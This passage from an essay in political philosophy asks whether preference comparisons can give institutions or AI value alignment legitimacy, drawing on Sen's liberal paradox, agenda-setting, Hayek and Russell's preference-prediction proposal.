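2. A government may force such people to comply only if it can offer them reasons that they could reasonably accept and has made the law by a fair procedure.
3. A record or prediction of what most people prefer is not such a reason, and making the record is not such a procedure.
4. So comparisons alone cannot give institutions legitimacy, the standing that gives people reason to accept a rule even if they would have preferred another.

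Iason Gabriel similarly argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that, because people hold different moral beliefs, the main task in aligning AI is to find fair principles they can endorse despite their disagreement. Even a perfect version of the simulated citizens' assembly in *Utility Engineering* would not meet this standard, because no citizens would have taken part.

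But people can also compare principles and procedures. In 1993, New Zealand held a binding referendum that gave voters only two options, their existing electoral system and a proportional one. About 54% chose the proportional system, and the country adopted it.

The referendum shows that a pairwise comparison can be part of a legitimate procedure, but the result's authority came from the arrangements around the vote. Every registered voter could take part, both sides could campaign, and Parliament had agreed in advance that the result would be binding. If a polling company had asked 1,000 people the same question and 54% had given the same answer, the electoral system would not have changed. Someone had to set up these arrangements before anybody could vote. A second comparison could settle which arrangements to use, but it would need arrangements of its own.

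Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate standards suited to its role, instead of having their preferences combined. People who negotiate can give reasons and suggest options that nobody had considered, which they can't do when they only pick between two given options. One participant in the food project thought that a policy should come from principles and not from decisions about individual cases. He chose the scoring rule he had written himself over the model fitted to his comparisons, although his rule predicted only 76% of his answers and the model predicted 90%.

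### Two people and one book

Suppose a man wants to practise a minority religion and 100 neighbours would rather he did not. Practising it would raise his utility by five units and lower each neighbour's by 0.1, so total utility would be higher if he abstained. Many people would say that the neighbours' wishes should not count at all. Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that preferences over outcomes can conflict with liberty even without a large majority, and even if nobody adds up utilities.

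His example has two people, Prude and Lewd, and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel once notorious for its sex scenes. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would rather Prude had to, because that would be more amusing.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
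| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

The argument has two premises. Each person should have the final say on at least one private matter, which here is whether to read the book when the alternative is that nobody does. And if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. These premises give the following rankings:

- Nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it, because this is Prude's decision and he would rather not.
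- Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it, because this is Lewd's decision and he would like to.
- Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it, because both of them prefer this.

The rankings form a cycle, so whichever outcome society picks, one of the two conditions implies that another is better. Sen concludes that no rule can meet both conditions for every possible set of preferences. Unlike with Arrow's theorem, knowing how strong people's preferences are does not help. A rule that adds up utilities respects unanimous preferences but gives up people's control over private matters.

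If both men do as they like with the book, Prude leaves it closed and Lewd reads it, although both would prefer that Prude read it instead of Lewd. They could agree that Prude will read the book and Lewd will not. But Prude would be tempted to pretend, so somebody would have to check that he was reading, which would conflict with protecting his liberty.

It seems better to ignore what people want for other people's private lives. If we count only Prude's wish not to read and Lewd's wish to read, Lewd gets the book and there is no conflict. But we then have to decide which matters are private. A neighbour's choice of novels surely is, but his smoking may harm the people next door, and parents disagree with governments about who should decide what children read. We cannot use preferences to define what is private if we need that definition to decide which preferences count. A society could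 instead fix people's rights first and use comparisons only to choose among the options that remain. That would work, but we would have to give up the claim that comparisons can settle everything.

### Who chooses the options

Comparisons are supposed to give power to the people who answer. An organiser can keep much of it:

1. Respondents can choose only among the options that someone shows them.
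2. The selection and order of the options can change the result when nobody has changed their mind.
3. So whoever sets the options holds part of the power that respondents appear to have.

When the 60 and 40 people ranked three hospital plans, removing an unpopular plan changed the winner, so the result depends on which plans are included. It also depends on the order of votes when majorities form a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. If a chairwoman starts with A against B, A wins and then loses to C. If she starts with B against C, B wins and then loses to A. If she starts with A against C, C wins and then loses to B. She can therefore make any plan win by saving it for the last vote.

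Organisers made similar choices in all three trials. Koster and colleagues designed the game and picked the rival schemes, although they used simulated votes to look for the toughest rival in a large family of schemes. OpenAI acknowledges that the prompts it selected shaped the feedback. In the food project, the people who eat the food had no vote. Lee and colleagues explain that these people rarely know where the food comes from and 412 Food Rescue had no contact details for them, so employees of the charities represented their interests. Almost all the participants were white. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) finds that projects of this kind vary widely and lack shared principles, so there is also no agreed standard for judging such decisions.

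The natural remedy is to let respondents propose options and criteria. Lee and colleagues chose the facts about charities from earlier interviews with the same groups of people. In *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's participants could also write their own criteria for a good answer and rate each one from −10 to 10. The researchers removed unclear and irrelevant entries, which left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts, including some criteria they had written in advance. In a later test with new answers, scores based on these criteria predicted which of two answers a person preferred a little over 60% of the time, not much better than the 50% expected by chance.

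Even so, participants did not see or rate the criteria that others had written, so nobody knows how much support a new idea would have had. Hitzig and colleagues also made a shorter list with at most four compatible criteria per prompt, and they note that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. Letting participants propose criteria therefore reduces the organiser's control over which ones are considered, but somebody still decides which to leave out. OpenAI published the full list, so outsiders can see what the shorter one omits.

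### What nobody knows about a whole society

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek pointed out that the facts an economy depends on are scattered among millions of people. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less, although few of them know why. No planner has to collect the facts about each factory. His point raises a problem for anyone who wants to compare societies:

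1. What happens under a set of institutions depends on countless local facts, on how people respond to the rules, and on things that nobody has invented yet.
2. No respondent or forecaster can know all of this.
3. So people who compare two societies are comparing descriptions, and cannot tell how closely either matches what would happen.

The investment game shows how easily a forecast can fail. Koster and colleagues also trained a scheme on simulated players who rationally maximised their own gains. When endowments were unequal, it paid most of the fund to the three poorer players, which should have pleased a majority. But real players with ten coins soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost out too. Of 736 people who tried both, 57.2% preferred the scheme trained on human behaviour. A wrong assumption about one player was enough to spoil a scheme for four people who made one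 decision per round, and forecasts of a whole society rest on far more assumptions.

People can avoid some of this forecasting by trying the alternatives. The players voted after living under each scheme for ten rounds, so they did not have to predict how they would fare. A country can similarly test a rule in one region for a few years and then ask the people who lived under it. Such trials are much better evidence than a description of the rule, though they can mislead. For example, a regional tax might drive firms into the next region, which a national tax would not do.

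Hayek's point also applies to other ways of choosing institutions. Voters do not know what a party's programme will lead to either, but they do not have to rank complete futures, because they can judge the results after a few years and vote the government out. His argument therefore counts heavily against choosing a whole society at once, but much less against comparing one rule at a time and keeping the option to reverse it.

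### Predicting preferences instead of installing values

Russell has often been asked whose values he would put into machines. According to Noema, he replies that he would not put in anyone's. He wants machines to predict which life each person would prefer, while treating the predictions as highly uncertain and incomplete. In principle, a machine could have a separate model for every person on Earth. If an action affects only people who share a preference, the machine would follow that preference. If it affects people who disagree, the machine would have to make trade-offs, and Russell points out that any other decision-maker would too.

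The proposal helps most with ignorance. Suppose a reform has a 60% chance of making a country 10 points better off and a 40% chance of making it 20 points worse off. A machine that considered only the most likely result would introduce the reform, despite an expected loss of 2 points. A machine that took the uncertainty into account would look for a way to learn more. If a trial on 1% of the population could show which result to expect, the country could adopt the reform only if it worked, for an expected gain of almost 6 points. No trial can reveal what people will invent in 50 years, but a machine built this way would at least have a reason to prefer reversible steps.

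Predicting preferences also reduces the influence of whoever writes the queries, because a machine could consider lives that none of the queries described. Some of that influence passes to whoever decides how to weigh one person's utility against another's. Russell mentions adding up everyone's utilities as a simple possibility, but this requires a common scale. The designer would have to choose that scale, and the choice could determine whose preferences prevail.

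The proposal does little about adapted preferences. A machine could correctly predict that a widow in the Calcutta survey would not complain about her health. Being uncertain about its predictions would not help, because the problem would lie in what she had learned to expect, not in the prediction. A separate model for each person is also no substitute for consent, just as the surgeon's prediction is not. A model could record someone's dislike of theft and still recommend one theft to prevent two.

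In discussing liberty, Russell says that if someone's religious belief requires killing another person, the victim's right to life outweighs the belief every time, and that this limits how much weight such beliefs can have. In most cases a sum of utilities would give the same result, because the victim loses far more than the believer gains. But if each believer's preference has any fixed weight above zero, enough believers would outweigh one victim. To protect the victim every time, a machine needs a rule that holds whatever the sum is, and Russell's predictions do not provide one.

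This would be a serious flaw in a design for a constitution, but Russell mainly wants to prevent machines from causing a catastrophe. He notes that they could get most moral dilemmas wrong without causing one. His proposal seems much better suited to preventing catastrophe than to settling how people should govern themselves.

### Advice, tie-breaking and final authority

The objections matter less when comparisons have less power, as in OpenAI's consultation, where they served as advice. Officials can allow for the weaknesses of advice. They can send doctors to widows even when few widows complain about their health, or notice that a survey left out the people who eat the donated food and ask them. But officials can also ignore advice they dislike. A government could make this harder by publishing the answers before it decides and explaining any decision that departs from them.

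Comparisons can also break ties between options that satisfy rules people have already agreed on. A staff member at 412 Food Rescue said she might use the groups' rankings this way when two charities were similar. Similarly, a parliament might require every kidney plan to treat patients of all religions equally and to keep yearly deaths within five of the lowest achievable number. If three plans met these requirements, it could choose among them by surveying patients and the public.

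Used like this, comparisons avoid several of the objections. Nobody votes on private matters such as Prude's reading, because the rules exclude them, and the rules have whatever legitimacy the parliament has. But the parliament has to define in advance how close two plans must be to count as tied. With a margin of five deaths the survey would decide little, but with a margin of 500 it would decide almost everything that matters, and it would be misleading to call it a tie-breaker.

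Giving comparisons final authority is reasonable in some small groups. In the investment game, everyone affected could vote, everyone had tried both schemes, and the winning scheme applied to only four rounds, played for a few pounds. None of these conditions holds for the basic institutions of a society. Children and future generations cannot vote, nobody has lived under all the alternatives, and a bad choice may last for decades. Binding referendums come closest to giving comparisons final authority, but in many countries courts or constitutions limit them.

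A society could vote to give a preference model the final say over its laws, which would partly answer the objection about consent. But people's views and circumstances would change, so they would need a way to inspect the model's decisions, challenge them and withdraw its power, and keeping these rights would leave the final say with them.
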